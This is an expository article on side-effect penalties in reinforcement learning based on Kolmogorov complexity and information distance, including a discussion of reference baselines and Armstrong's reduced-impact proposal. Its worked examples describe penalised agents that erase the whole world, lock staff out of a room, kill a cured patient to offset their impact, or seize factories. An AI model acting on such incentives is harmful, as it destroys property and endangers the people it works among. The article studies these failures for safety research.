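# Conditional Complexity as a Penalty for Side Effects in Reward Design

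## Side effects, reward penalties and the length of descriptions

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The agent has no incentive to preserve anything the reward function leaves out, so it will damage such things whenever that saves a little effort. A change that the task does not require is called a side effect.

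Some remedies for side effects reduce an agent's reward by a general penalty for changing the world. One of them measures the change in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of the resulting world from a record of how the world was, or of how it would have been without the agent. The idea applies algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of how short a description can be, to AI safety. Little has been written directly about it, most of that informal, and no published experiment seems to have trained an agent on such a penalty.

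### Why the vase breaks

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a negative reward for breaking it, but the room also contains furniture, wiring and people, and the designer can't list everything the robot might harm.

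Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write because the designer has thought about the task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, so most omissions occur there. Lindner et al. use the term "side effect" only for damage that would remain even if the agent followed the best possible policy for the reward as written, so better training would not prevent it.

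Small experiments support this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of toy test environments, includes a grid where the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The reward covers only the goal. A separate performance score deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't push it out again. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo and colleagues ran an agent with no extra reward term in similar environments. It pushed the box into the corner and, in another grid, broke a vase although a harmless route to the goal existed. The agents in the exact version of the experiment had converged on the optimal policy, so breaking the vase was part of earning the highest available reward.

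The general remedy has the form

R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where s is the state that the agent has brought about, b is a reference state (the baseline), d measures how far s deviates from b, and λ is a weight of zero or more. Lindner and colleagues find that most proposals in the literature fit this template. It rests on an assumption that they take over from earlier work: people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so "leave things roughly as they are" is a crude but usable substitute for the environment part of the reward.

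An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of λ. Delivering the box earns the robot 10 points, but it loses 2 of them for the extra time if it walks round the vase. Moving the box counts as 1 unit of deviation, and breaking the vase adds 3 more.

| Plan | Task reward | Deviation | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight through the vase | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 | −30 |
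| Round the vase | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 6 | −2 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.5 the robot still breaks the vase, and at λ = 2 it goes around the vase. At λ = 10 it does not move, because even the delivery the designer wanted changes the world. The plan switches at λ = 2/3, where 10 − 4λ equals 8 − λ, and again at λ = 8, where 8 − λ reaches zero.

The same weighing can permit a destructive act when the task needs it. Krakovna, Orseau, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs, both of which are irreversible. Walking into the vase gains the agent very little, so a moderate penalty outweighs the gain. Breaking the eggs brings a task reward large enough to exceed the same penalty. The penalty does not depend on the designer's intentions, so the task reward has to reflect them.

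The range from 2/3 to 8 is wide, but Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warned that the useful range of the weight can be very small and hard to find safely. Suppose the detour in the example is so slow that going round earns only 3 points. The robot then goes round only when λ lies between 7/3 and 3. A cautious designer who starts at 4.2 and lowers λ by 1 at a time sees the robot stand still at 4.2 and 3.2, then walk through the vase at 2.2. If going round earns less than 2.5 points, no value of λ produces the detour.

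λ also acts as an exchange rate between d and the reward, which need not be in the same units. It also corresponds to a limit on deviation. In the original table, λ = 2 selects the same plan as the instruction "earn as much as you can with at most 1 unit of deviation". Neither interpretation determines what d should be, and the example assigns units of deviation without explaining how to measure them.

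### Measuring a string by its shortest program

Bits are a candidate for those units. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently hit on a way to measure the information in a single object, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) set out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string here is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s, so any digital record qualifies. The programs run on one fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can simulate every other, and they are self-delimiting: no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one, so the machine can tell where a program stops. (There is a variant without this condition, plain complexity. The two differ only by a logarithmic amount, as Nannen (2003) explains in *A Short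 Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity*.)

The program "print 0, n times" can produce a string of a million zeros, and it consists of fixed code plus the number n. Writing n in self-delimiting form takes about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, with logarithms to base 2, or roughly 30 bits when n is a million. The string's complexity is therefore at most about 30 bits plus the length of the fixed code.

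A program can always print the results of a million fair coin tosses by containing the whole string, which makes the program slightly over a million bits long. Almost certainly no much shorter program exists, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in 1,024 of any given length has a program ten bits shorter than itself, and at most one in 2^100 has a program a hundred bits shorter.

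A short program computes the first million binary digits of π, so their complexity is close to that of the zeros, even though they look like coin tosses. K is low whenever a short rule exists, even if nobody has noticed it.

Each of these figures includes some fixed code, whose length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate it with LISP and Java. A translator written in LISP can turn any Java program into an equivalent LISP program. Placing it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x, so K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c, where c depends on the length of the translator but not on x. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. For any two universal languages, then, the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

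A penalty for change needs a comparison between two strings, and for this there is conditional complexity. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer also receives y as input, free of charge. Let y be the record of a million coin tosses:

- If x is identical to y, the program is "copy the input", and K(x|y) is a small constant.
- If x differs from y in one randomly chosen place, the program also has to name the place. That takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is just over a million.
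- If x differs in a hundred randomly chosen places, the number of ways to choose them is the binomial coefficient "1,000,000 choose 100", whose logarithm is about 1,470. The program needs about that many bits.
- If x is the record of a million fresh tosses, y is no help, and K(x|y) is about a million.

The saving that one string brings to the description of another is their algorithmic mutual information,

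I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

up to a constant, where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings and keeps them apart. Suppose that x repeats the first half of y and then continues with half a million fresh tosses. Each string alone has a complexity of about a million bits, and the pair needs about 1.5 million, so the two share half a million bits. The measure is symmetric: x is as informative about y as y is about x.

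Joint and conditional complexity are connected by the chain rule:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to an error of logarithmic size.

The upper bound is easy to prove. A program can run the shortest program for x, pass its output to the shortest program that computes y from x, and print both, so the complexity of the pair is at most the sum on the right plus a constant. It is harder to prove that no program for the pair can be shorter than this sum by more than a logarithmic amount, which Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin did for plain complexity.

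The error term arises because no general procedure can compute K(x) from x alone. If the computer receives x*, the shortest program for x, instead of x, the error shrinks to a constant, because running x* produces x and the length of x* is K(x). For records of a million bits, the logarithmic error is on the order of tens of bits. This is negligible compared with half a million shared bits, but it is as large as the description of the single altered coin toss in the list above.

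Claude Shannon's entropy, introduced in 1948, is also measured in bits and is easy to confuse with K. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, whereas K is a property of a single string, whatever process produced it. For a source that emits message x with probability p(x), entropy is the sum of p(x) · log(1/p(x)) over all messages, and it equals, to within one bit, the average length of a message under the best possible code for that source. Grünwald and Vitányi give the extreme case of a source with only two possible messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, yet K can be arbitrarily large for both messages. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two million-bit random strings to send. A receiver who already has both strings needs only one bit to identify the one chosen, while a receiver who has neither needs a million.

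The two quantities agree on average when the distribution is simple. For any computable distribution, the expected value of K exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. In the coin-toss case, the distribution's complexity is huge because a description of it has to contain both strings.

Kolmogorov argued for the new measure, K, on the grounds that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams but not a novel, since nobody knows what distribution a novel is drawn from. The history of the world is more like the novel, which is a large part of why K appeals to anyone who wants to compare one world with one history. However, no program can compute K(x) for every x.

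### The penalty in bits

Put conditional complexity in the place of the deviation term and the result is

R(w) = R_task(w) − λ · K(w|h)

where w is a string that describes the resulting world at some chosen level of detail and h is the reference history, the string with which the world is compared. The weight λ is now a price per bit.

The formula also applies to the box and the vase, again with invented figures. Suppose the record of the room lists 1,024 objects, each with one of 1,024 possible positions and a mark for intact or broken. Let h be the record if the robot had never entered. Getting from h to the record with the box delivered takes 10 bits to name the box and 10 to name its new position. If the vase is broken, naming it takes another 10 bits. With the original task rewards, and ignoring the fixed code, walking through the vase scores 10 − 30λ and going round it scores 8 − 20λ.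 The robot goes round when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

Describing the delivery takes twice as many bits as describing the broken vase, though most vase owners would consider the breakage worse. The number of bits also depends heavily on the record's level of detail. If the record tracks 200 numbered fragments of the vase, each at a position with no pattern, describing the breakage takes about 2,000 more bits, and the lower end of the window drops from 0.2 to about 0.001.

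Setting the fixed code aside favored the penalty. Switching from one universal computer to another can shift each value of K(w|h) by up to the constant c of the invariance theorem, so the gap between two plans can shift by up to 2c. Translators between real programming languages run to many thousands of bits, while only 10 bits of penalty protect the vase. There is also no neutral machine to use instead. One can build a universal computer on which the single bit 1 is a complete program that prints the record of a wrecked room, while every ordinary program runs as before behind an extra leading 0. The invariance theorem still holds for this computer, with a constant large enough to contain a description of the wrecked room. The theorem guarantees agreement between machines only about differences well above the constant, so a penalty in bits can be objective only for large changes.

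The chain rule gives another view of the same term. Up to logarithmic error,

K(w|h) ≈ K(w) − I(h:w).

The penalty is the complexity of the resulting world minus the information it shares with the history. An agent can lower the penalty by keeping more of what the history contains, which resembles caution, but it can also do so by making the world simpler, which does not resemble caution.

The closest match to this formula in the literature is in Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Armstrong imagines an AI that is rewarded for each paperclip it makes, up to a thousand, and penalized for its impact. The penalty compares a forecast of the future in which the AI's code is released into the world with a forecast in which a chance event erases the code first. One of several penalties he suggests is the amount of extra information needed to describe each forecast given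 the other. His forecasts are probability distributions over worlds, so K(w|h), which compares one world with one history, simplifies his version. Armstrong wrote the post to ask for mathematical help, and he raised the difficulty that the shortest description of the future with the AI might just be the AI's source code plus the fact that it ran.

Other work uses related quantities for different purposes. In the discussion under Benthall's *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, the complexity of the universe given a record of humanity is something a powerful machine might try to raise. In *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller counts as good when it lowers the complexity of the output of the system it controls.

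Turning the formula into a working penalty requires choosing a measure, a reference and an approximation. K(w|h) counts the bits needed to get from the history to the world, while information distance takes the larger of that number and the number needed to get back. The reference could be the starting state, the course of events without the agent or the record of human history, and the same act can receive a different penalty under each. An agent that runs on a real computer also needs a computable stand-in for K, such as the output size of a file compressor or the probabilities of a predictive model.

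## Information distance between two worlds

K(w|h) can differ greatly from K(h|w), the number of bits needed to reconstruct the history h from the resulting world w. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, reject one-way conditional complexity as a distance for this reason. They give the example of the empty string. A program can ignore its input and print nothing, so the empty string takes almost no bits to produce even from a long random string, which is not close to it in any ordinary sense. In a side-effect penalty, the closest analogue of the empty string is a world with everything wiped out.

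### One program for both directions

Bennett et al. define the information distance between x and y as the length of the shortest single program that prints y when it receives x and prints x when it receives y. Because the program works in both directions, it can't be shorter than the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x). It never needs to be much longer than their sum, because one can join two one-way programs.

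For two independent random strings of n bits, the lower figure is the right one. Write a 1 for every position where the strings differ and a 0 for every position where they agree. The result, their exclusive-or, has n bits, and flipping the marked positions turns either string into the other. One n-bit program replaces two. Bennett et al. prove that this kind of overlap is always available, so that the information distance is

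E(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

up to an error of logarithmic size.

Bauwens (2020) gives a short proof for plain complexity in *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*. For a given number n, two strings are joined by a line if each can be computed from the other by a program shorter than n bits. There are fewer than 2^n such programs, so fewer than 2^n lines meet at any string. The lines are then coloured one at a time so that no two lines at the same string have the same colour. Each new line touches fewer than 2^n existing lines at each end, so 2^(n+1) colours are enough, and n + 1 bits suffice to name one. A program that contains the colour and receives either string can search for the line of that colour at that string and print the string at the other end. The search may take extremely long, but running time does not count here.

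The match is slightly worse for self-delimiting programs. Bauwens shows that for some pairs of n-bit strings, the two-way program must be longer than E by order log log n, but that the excess shrinks to a constant for strings of equal length when E is at least 1.01 log n. These differences are too small to matter for a penalty.

The sum K(x|y) + K(y|x) is an alternative distance that lies between E and 2E, up to logarithmic terms. Bennett et al. interpret it physically. A reversible computer, which never discards information while it runs, needs about K(y|x) bits from outside to turn x into y. It ends with about K(x|y) leftover bits, which must be erased to leave only y. For a history h and a world w, K(w|h) measures the information that is new in w, and K(h|w) measures the information in h that is lost.

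E is a metric, with some small print. A metric has to be zero exactly when the two objects are identical, it has to be the same in both directions, and a detour through a third object must never be shorter than the direct route. The second condition holds by construction. For the third, a program can get from x to z by running the shortest program from x to y and then the shortest program from y to z, so

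K(z|x) ≤ K(y|x) + K(z|y) + c

and the same holds in reverse. Running one program after the other like this relies on the self-delimiting format. Without it, Bauwens notes, the inequality fails at this precision and holds only up to a logarithmic term. The first condition fails slightly because even "copy the input" is a program with some length. Bennett et al. repair both defects by adding a constant to the distance between any two different strings and setting the distance from a string to itself to zero.

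### Relative distance

Because E is an absolute number of bits, large objects tend to be far from everything. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, found this unsuitable for comparing genomes. *E. coli* has about 4.77 million base pairs and its close relative *Haemophilus influenzae* about 1.86 million. At two bits per base, ignoring compression, the genomes contain about 9.5 and 3.7 million bits. Even if the larger genome contained all of the smaller one, describing the rest of *E. coli* would take 5.8 million bits. An unrelated bacterium with a genome as short as that of *H. influenzae* would be only 3.7 million bits from it, and so would count as a closer relative than *E. coli*.

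Li et al. therefore divide by the complexity of the more complex object:

d(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

Their exact version conditions on the shortest programs for x and y, not x and y themselves, which changes the numerator only by a logarithmic amount. The normalised distance runs from about 0 to about 1, and it equals 1 minus the ratio of the mutual information to the larger complexity. In the bacterial example, *E. coli* could now be as close as 0.61, while the unrelated species is at 1. The normalised distance is still a metric, up to errors that shrink as the objects become more complex.

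The choice of denominator matters because dividing by the joint complexity K(x,y) would put two unrelated random strings at a distance of 1/2 instead of 1, and dividing by length breaks the triangle inequality. Li et al. also tried the one-way quantity on the mitochondrial DNA of 20 mammals, using a DNA compressor in place of K. The resulting family tree wrongly put a marsupial among the ferungulates, the group that includes cats, horses and whales.

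### Four changes to a world of 1,000 cells

These quantities are easier to compare in an invented world with 1,000 cells, where each cell holds a random byte (a number from 0 to 255) in the reference history h. No description of h is shorter than the full list of bytes, so K(h) is about 8,000 bits. The figures below leave out fixed code and logarithmic terms.

| Change from h to w | History to world | World to history | Distance E | Sum | Normalised distance | Mutual information |
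| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) One cell gets a new random value | 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 0.002 | 7,982 |
| (b) Every cell becomes zero | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 0 |
| (c) Every cell gets a new random byte | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 1 | 0 |
| (d) h stays and 8,000 random bits join it | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 8,000 |

In (a), the program must specify the cell, which takes log₂ 1,000 or about 10 bits, and its new value, which takes about 8. Reversing the change also takes about 18 bits, for the cell and its old value. A single 18-bit program can work in both directions if it contains the cell's location and the exclusive-or of the old and new values.

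In (b), the program "replace every byte of the input with zero" needs no further information, so K(w|h) is close to zero. The zeros contain no information about h, so recovering h takes the full 8,000 bits.

In (c), neither world helps describe the other. In (d), a program given w can recover h by printing the first half. The new world has a complexity of 16,000 bits, so the normalised distance is 8,000/16,000.

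The first column shows the penalty from the previous section, which is smaller for erasing the world than for changing one cell. The erased world is missing 8,000 bits that h contained, but K(w|h) does not count missing bits.

Suppose an agent's task is to set cell 417 to zero, for a reward of 10 points. If it changes only that cell, the penalty K(w|h) is about 10 bits, because the program has to name the cell. Setting every cell to zero also completes the task, and the penalty is then about 0 bits because the program doesn't have to single out a cell. The careful plan scores 10 − 10λ and the destructive plan scores 10, so the agent prefers the destructive plan at every positive λ, and more strongly as λ rises. With E as the penalty, the careful plan is still penalized about 10 bits, since a program that reverses it only has to pick out the right cell among a handful of zero cells and supply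 its old byte. The destructive plan is penalized 8,000 bits.

A gap of 10 or 18 bits is well within the constant of the invariance theorem, so on some universal computers the one-cell change would take a shorter program than erasure. But on any universal computer, erasure takes the shorter program once the task is large enough. Suppose the task in a world of a million cells is to zero 100,000 cells scattered without a pattern. Specifying those cells takes about 469,000 bits, while erasing the whole world takes the same short program as before.

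A penalty on K(h|w) alone has the opposite fault. It does not penalize (d), so the agent may add anything to the world as long as the old contents remain recoverable.

E avoids both faults but treats (b), (c) and (d) as equally large changes. The sum separates (c), where everything is both lost and replaced, from the other two. The normalised distance separates (d), where the history survives. None of them can separate an act from its reversal, because they are all symmetric: adding the 8,000 bits in (d) has the same value as later deleting them. People usually mind demolition more than construction. A designer who agrees could keep the two directions apart and subtract

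λ_new · K(w|h) + λ_lost · K(h|w)

with a higher price for loss. Nothing in the theory determines the ratio of the two prices.

Bennett et al. connect the difference between the directions, K(h|w) − K(w|h), with the heat a computer has to give off in turning one string into another, measured as bits erased minus bits supplied. This difference would make a poor penalty because replacing the whole world, as in (c), would score 0, and the addition in (d) would score −8,000, which would act as a bonus for the agent.

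Normalising makes the penalty for local damage almost disappear as the record of the world grows, unless λ grows with it. Changing one cell out of a million takes about 28 bits, 20 to identify the cell and 8 for its new value. Dividing by a total complexity of 8 million bits gives 0.0000035, compared with 0.002 for the same act in the 1,000-cell world. This scaling is desirable when comparing genomes, but a broken vase matters just as much to its owner in a large world as in a small one.

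### Why the distance is called universal

The strongest result about E, from Bennett et al., compares it with every distance D that is a metric and meets two further conditions. First, some procedure can approximate D from above, so that with more computing time the estimates only fall and eventually reach the true value. Second, for each x, the sum of 2^(−D(x,y)) over all other strings y is at most 1. This means that at most 2^d other strings can lie within distance d of x, which excludes trivial distances such as "1 for any two different strings".

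For every such D there is a constant c_D with

E(x,y) ≤ D(x,y) + c_D for all x and y.

The crowding condition is exactly the requirement for a self-delimiting code, so given x, one can assign each y a codeword of about D(x,y) bits. A program that includes the procedure for D can decode it, so K(y|x) can't exceed D(x,y) by more than the length of the program's fixed part. The same argument bounds K(x|y).

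Bennett et al. illustrate this with a photograph and its negative. People see two versions of one picture, but the Hamming distance between them, which counts differing positions, is the largest possible. E is tiny because "invert every pixel" is a short program. Vitányi (2012), in *Information Distance*, a later survey with the same main title, writes that the normalised version picks out the dominant feature two objects share.

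This universality means that E is the smallest admissible distance, up to a constant. If E is large, the two worlds are also far apart under every admissible measure that is not itself very complicated, so a large penalty is good evidence of a large change. But a small E does not guarantee a small change, because the worlds may agree closely in one describable respect and differ in every respect that people care about. Computing E more accurately does not solve this problem, since the low value may be correct.

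*The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* applies the same distance to psychology. It argues that minimality is a virtue there because a minimal distance makes the least commitment to a particular notion of similarity, and so is a natural null hypothesis about how people judge likeness. That seems reasonable for psychology, where the aim is to avoid prejudging how minds compare things. But a designer who wants to protect vases needs a distance that either gives vases particular weight or overestimates change, and E does neither.

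### Ranking possible worlds

Philosophers needed a distance between worlds before AI safety researchers did. In the tradition of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true when the match lights in the closest worlds to ours where I strike it. Critics have long complained that nobody says how to measure closeness. In *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity*, Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022) propose encoding the actual state of the world and each alternative as binary strings, x and x′, and ranking the alternatives by the normalised distance between x and x′. A side-effect penalty needs the same comparison, although their work is not about rewards.

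The paper illustrates the ranking with three worlds at distances 0.82, 0.55 and 0.15. It converts these distances to probabilities by computing e^(−distance) for each world and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives about 23%, 31% and 46%. The order is sensible, but the probabilities are very close together because a distance between 0 and 1 can produce only weights between 0.37 and 1. A world that shares nothing with ours would get more than a third of the weight of an exact copy.

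For the 1,000 cells, their ranking puts (a) closest to h and (d) second, with the erased and rerandomised worlds tied for farthest.

Corrêa and de Oliveira's main example is a lottery that draws five numbers from 256 possibilities. Ana's ticket has 71, 43, 66, 87 and 99, and the draw is 71, 43, 66, 87 and 100. They argue that a fair draw can't be described more briefly than by listing its numbers, so all the worlds that differ only in the last number are equally distant from the actual one. The world in which Ana wins is therefore no closer than the others, even though her last number was off by only one.

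The conclusion is roughly right, but it doesn't follow exactly from the paper's formula. The draw is incompressible on its own, but the distance depends on conditional complexity, and 99 is slightly easier to describe from 100 than 187 is. Going from 100 to 99 takes only the instruction "subtract one from the last number", while going from 100 to an arbitrary value takes about 8 bits to name it. A difference of at most 8 bits is within the margin of the fixed code, so "indistinguishable" would be safer than "equal".

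The numbers in the example do not support the claim either. Corrêa and de Oliveira report a value for each of Ana's five numbers, all close to 0.99 or 1, and each comes to about 20% after rescaling. The value for 71, whose binary form is 01000111, is 0.990048734794, which is e^(−0.01000111), with the binary digits read as a decimal fraction. The other four values follow the same pattern. The calculation does not use complexity, and any five values close to 1 would each rescale to about 20%. They also make two smaller mistakes, giving 1/252 as 0.004% instead of about 0.4% and printing the actual draw where Ana's winning numbers should be.

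Corrêa and de Oliveira add a second test because a world can closely resemble ours and still obey different laws. In their example, the only difference is that the speaker is a wizard who can break the laws of physics at will. The test looks for the simplest environment (a program that plays the role of natural law) that can produce each state. An environment e has weight 2^(−K(e)), SI(x) stands for the simplest environment that can produce x, and the test takes the ratio SI(x)/SI(x′). Since environments are not numbers and can't be divided, SI(x) presumably means the weight of that environment.

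They write that this ratio is approximately 0 when the same environment produced both states, but a number divided by itself is 1. Perhaps they meant the logarithm of the ratio, which would be 0.

The test still fails if we take the logarithm. If an environment has to produce x without further input, the simplest environment for x is the shortest program for x. Its weight is 2^(−K(x)), and the logarithm of the ratio is K(x′) − K(x). In the 1,000-cell world this gives 0 for (c), where every cell has changed, and −8,000 for (b), where the cells are blank. Neither figure depends on the world's laws. Two different sets of laws could also be equally complex, and the test would then treat them as the same.

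A test for shared laws would have to separate the laws from the rest of each world's description, write each set of laws as its own string, and compare the strings, for instance by their information distance. Corrêa and de Oliveira do not propose such a test. They acknowledge that their method is uncomputable, that the space of all computable worlds is far too large to search, and that the universe may not be computable.

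### How the encoding enters

Information distance is defined between two strings, so a room, a city or a planet must first be encoded as a string. The invariance theorem deals with the choice of programming language, but the choice of encoding is separate. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) notes that, strictly speaking, Kolmogorov complexity applies to the binary words that represent objects and not to the objects.

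A sentence in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) seems to contradict this, since it states that the value varies only by a constant for any chosen encoding method. Both statements are correct for different kinds of encoding. Let T be a program that translates records from one format to another, and suppose that a second program undoes the translation. Anyone who has T(h) can recover h, run the shortest program from h to w, and translate the result. So

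K(T(w)|T(h)) ≤ K(w|h) + the length of the two translators + a constant

and the same argument in the other direction gives a matching lower bound. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, lists the general rule behind this: applying a computable function to a string adds at most the complexity of the function.

Changes of format that lose nothing are therefore harmless, apart from the constant. *Set theoretical Representations of Integers, I* (2008) includes the familiar case of whole numbers, whose complexity is the same up to a constant in binary, in decimal or as a row of strokes. An exception is representing a number as the size of a finite set that a program lists element by element. No general procedure can convert that into digits, because it can't determine when the list is complete, and the complexities then differ by more than a constant.

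A designer who thinks cell 417 is the most important in the world can't make the penalty for damaging it a thousand times larger by writing it into the record a thousand times, because one short program updates all the copies. The penalty rises only if the record includes additional facts about the cell that change along with it and that a program can't infer from one another.

Encodings that discard information are different, because no translator can restore what is missing. Suppose a coarser record keeps only one bit per cell, for whether its byte is 128 or more. K(h) drops from 8,000 to 1,000 bits. Changing one cell now takes 10 bits if the value crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so about half of all random changes carry no penalty. Corrêa and de Oliveira suggest leaving Mars, Alpha Centauri and the far side of the city out of the string when the question concerns a local event.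 That is sensible for judging a sentence about a match, but in a penalty it lets the agent damage anything left out of the string without being penalized, which was the original problem with the reward function.

Recording everything in fine detail doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the two lowest bits of every byte are sensor noise, fresh each time. Even if the agent does nothing, w then differs from h in 2,000 unpredictable bits, and K(w|h) is about 2,000. If the agent blanks every cell so that even the noisy bits read zero, K(w|h) is about 0. The penalty for doing nothing is now 2,000λ larger than the penalty for wiping the world. Under E, the distance is 2,000 bits for doing nothing and 8,000 for wiping, so wiping again gets the larger penalty, but the agent is still penalized heavily for doing nothing. Dropping the two noisy bits from the record removes this penalty, but someone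 first has to decide which differences between worlds are noise.

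## Choosing the reference history

In the last example, a robot that did nothing still received a penalty of 2,000 bits, because the sensor noise had changed since h was recorded. More important changes also happen without the robot. People move things, build houses and have children, and comparing the present with an old record penalizes the agent for all of these changes. The rule for choosing the baseline h therefore determines which changes add to the agent's penalty, and each of the usual rules creates its own incentive.

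### Three baselines

Suppose an agent has acted at steps 1 to t, and the penalty compares the resulting state with one of these references:

- The starting-state baseline is the state before the agent's first action.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached at step t if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached at step t if the agent had acted as it did up to step t − 1 and then done nothing for one step. The total penalty adds up the deviations at all steps.

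The third rule is the "stepwise" in the title of the relative-reachability paper by Krakovna, Orseau, Kumar and colleagues.

Measuring changes from the starting state can give the robot a reason to stop other people from working. In the room with 1,024 objects, at λ = 0.3, the robot delivered the box and walked round the vase for a score of 8 − 0.3 × 20 = 2. Suppose staff work in the room during the delivery and move 50 objects. Specifying which 50 takes about 284 bits, and their new positions take another 500. The penalty counts the staff's changes as well as the robot's, roughly 800 bits in all, so the score falls to about −231. If the robot first locks the staff out, the lock adds about 10 bits, which brings the total to 30 bits and the score to −1. Standing still while the staff work would score about −235. The robot therefore locks the door, and a higher λ only strengthens its reason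 to do so. Researchers call this behavior, in which an agent stops others from changing things because their changes count against it, interference.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive. The staff also move their 50 objects in the reference history, so their work is no longer a deviation, and locking them out would be a deviation of almost 800 bits.

But the inaction baseline can reward an agent for undoing the good it has done. Suppose a nursing robot earns 10 points when a test shows that a patient's infection has gone. Without treatment, she would have died that day. If she lives, the world grows more different from the one in which she died, say by 50 bits a day, or 1,500 bits after a month. At λ = 0.1, curing her and leaving her alone scores 10 − 150 = −140. If the robot kills her straight after the test, the world differs from the reference only in the details of her death.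 If those add 20 bits, the plan scores 10 − 2 = 8, while doing nothing scores 0. Cancelling the consequences of a completed task in this way is called offsetting. A reward for each day she stays alive would prevent it here only if it exceeded the daily penalty of 5 points.

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot has no reason to kill the patient. Once the treatment has worked, the next reference starts from a state in which she is alive, so killing her counts as a deviation, while leaving her alone does not. The robot also gains nothing by interfering with the staff, since each new reference already includes whatever they have just done.

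The stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If the robot lights a fuse, the world differs from the reference at that step only by the burning fuse, which is about 10 bits. At every later step the fuse is burning in the reference too, so the bomb goes off in both. The designer can fix this by simulating both branches forward with the agent inactive and comparing the outcomes, but that requires a long forecast at every step. The baseline also gives no credit for cleaning up. A robot that opens the front door to carry a box inside is penalized for opening it, and is penalized again if it closes the door before the rain comes in.

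| Baseline | Reason to stop other people's changes | Reason to undo the task's results | Delayed harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes, if the reward is already safe | Penalized once it happens |
| Inaction | No | Yes, if the reward is already safe | Penalized once it happens |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Penalized only with a forecast |

A record of human history is another possible reference, with different incentives again.

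### A wire that may fail

An agent needs some way to compute what would have happened if it had done nothing. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, from 2012, uses a random event to construct that alternative world. Armstrong starts by observing that when people face a ruthless superintelligence, its goal is the most important thing to know about the future. If an AI's impact is low, its goal should matter little, and the world should look much the same with or without it.

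In his setup, a "master" AI takes a single action, which is to write the source code S of a second AI, the "disciple". The code travels along a wire, where the random event X either lets it through (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0). The designers make X = 1 very likely because they want a working disciple. Before choosing S, the master uses its evidence about the world to compute the two forecasts that the penalty compares, P₁ assuming X = 1 and P₀ assuming X = 0. It then picks the S that best balances paperclips against the penalty.

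The wire makes "no disciple" an ordinary event with a probability above zero, so the master can condition on it, and nobody has to specify which laws of nature would have been suspended for the disciple not to exist. The master must still locate X correctly in its model of the world, which Armstrong considers a much simpler problem than the ones other approaches to counterfactuals face.

P₀ covers everything that would have happened without the disciple. This makes it an inaction baseline, which gives the disciple an incentive to offset its effects. The reward in Armstrong's example counts paperclips created, so a disciple that makes a thousand and later melts them down keeps its reward and may bring the world closer to P₀.

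Armstrong explains why we can't compare the forecasts by simply adding up |P₁(w) − P₀(w)| over every possible world w. A fully described world either contains the active disciple or doesn't, so practically every world has a probability close to zero in one of the two forecasts. If the forecasts have no world in common, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the disciple makes one paperclip or conquers the planet.

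### Coarse-graining by millions of measurements

His first remedy is to ignore most of the detail. The designers choose a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the amount of pesticide strawberry growers use. Worlds with very similar measurements go into one group W, and the penalty is the sum of |P₁(W) − P₀(W)| over the groups. A group can now contain worlds with the disciple and worlds without it.

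In an invented example, the only measurement is economic growth, grouped as low, normal or high. Without the disciple, the probabilities of these groups are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. A disciple that quietly makes paperclips might shift them to 0.20, 0.59 and 0.21, a total difference of 0.02. One that seizes factories might shift them to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a total difference of 1, so the penalty now distinguishes the two.

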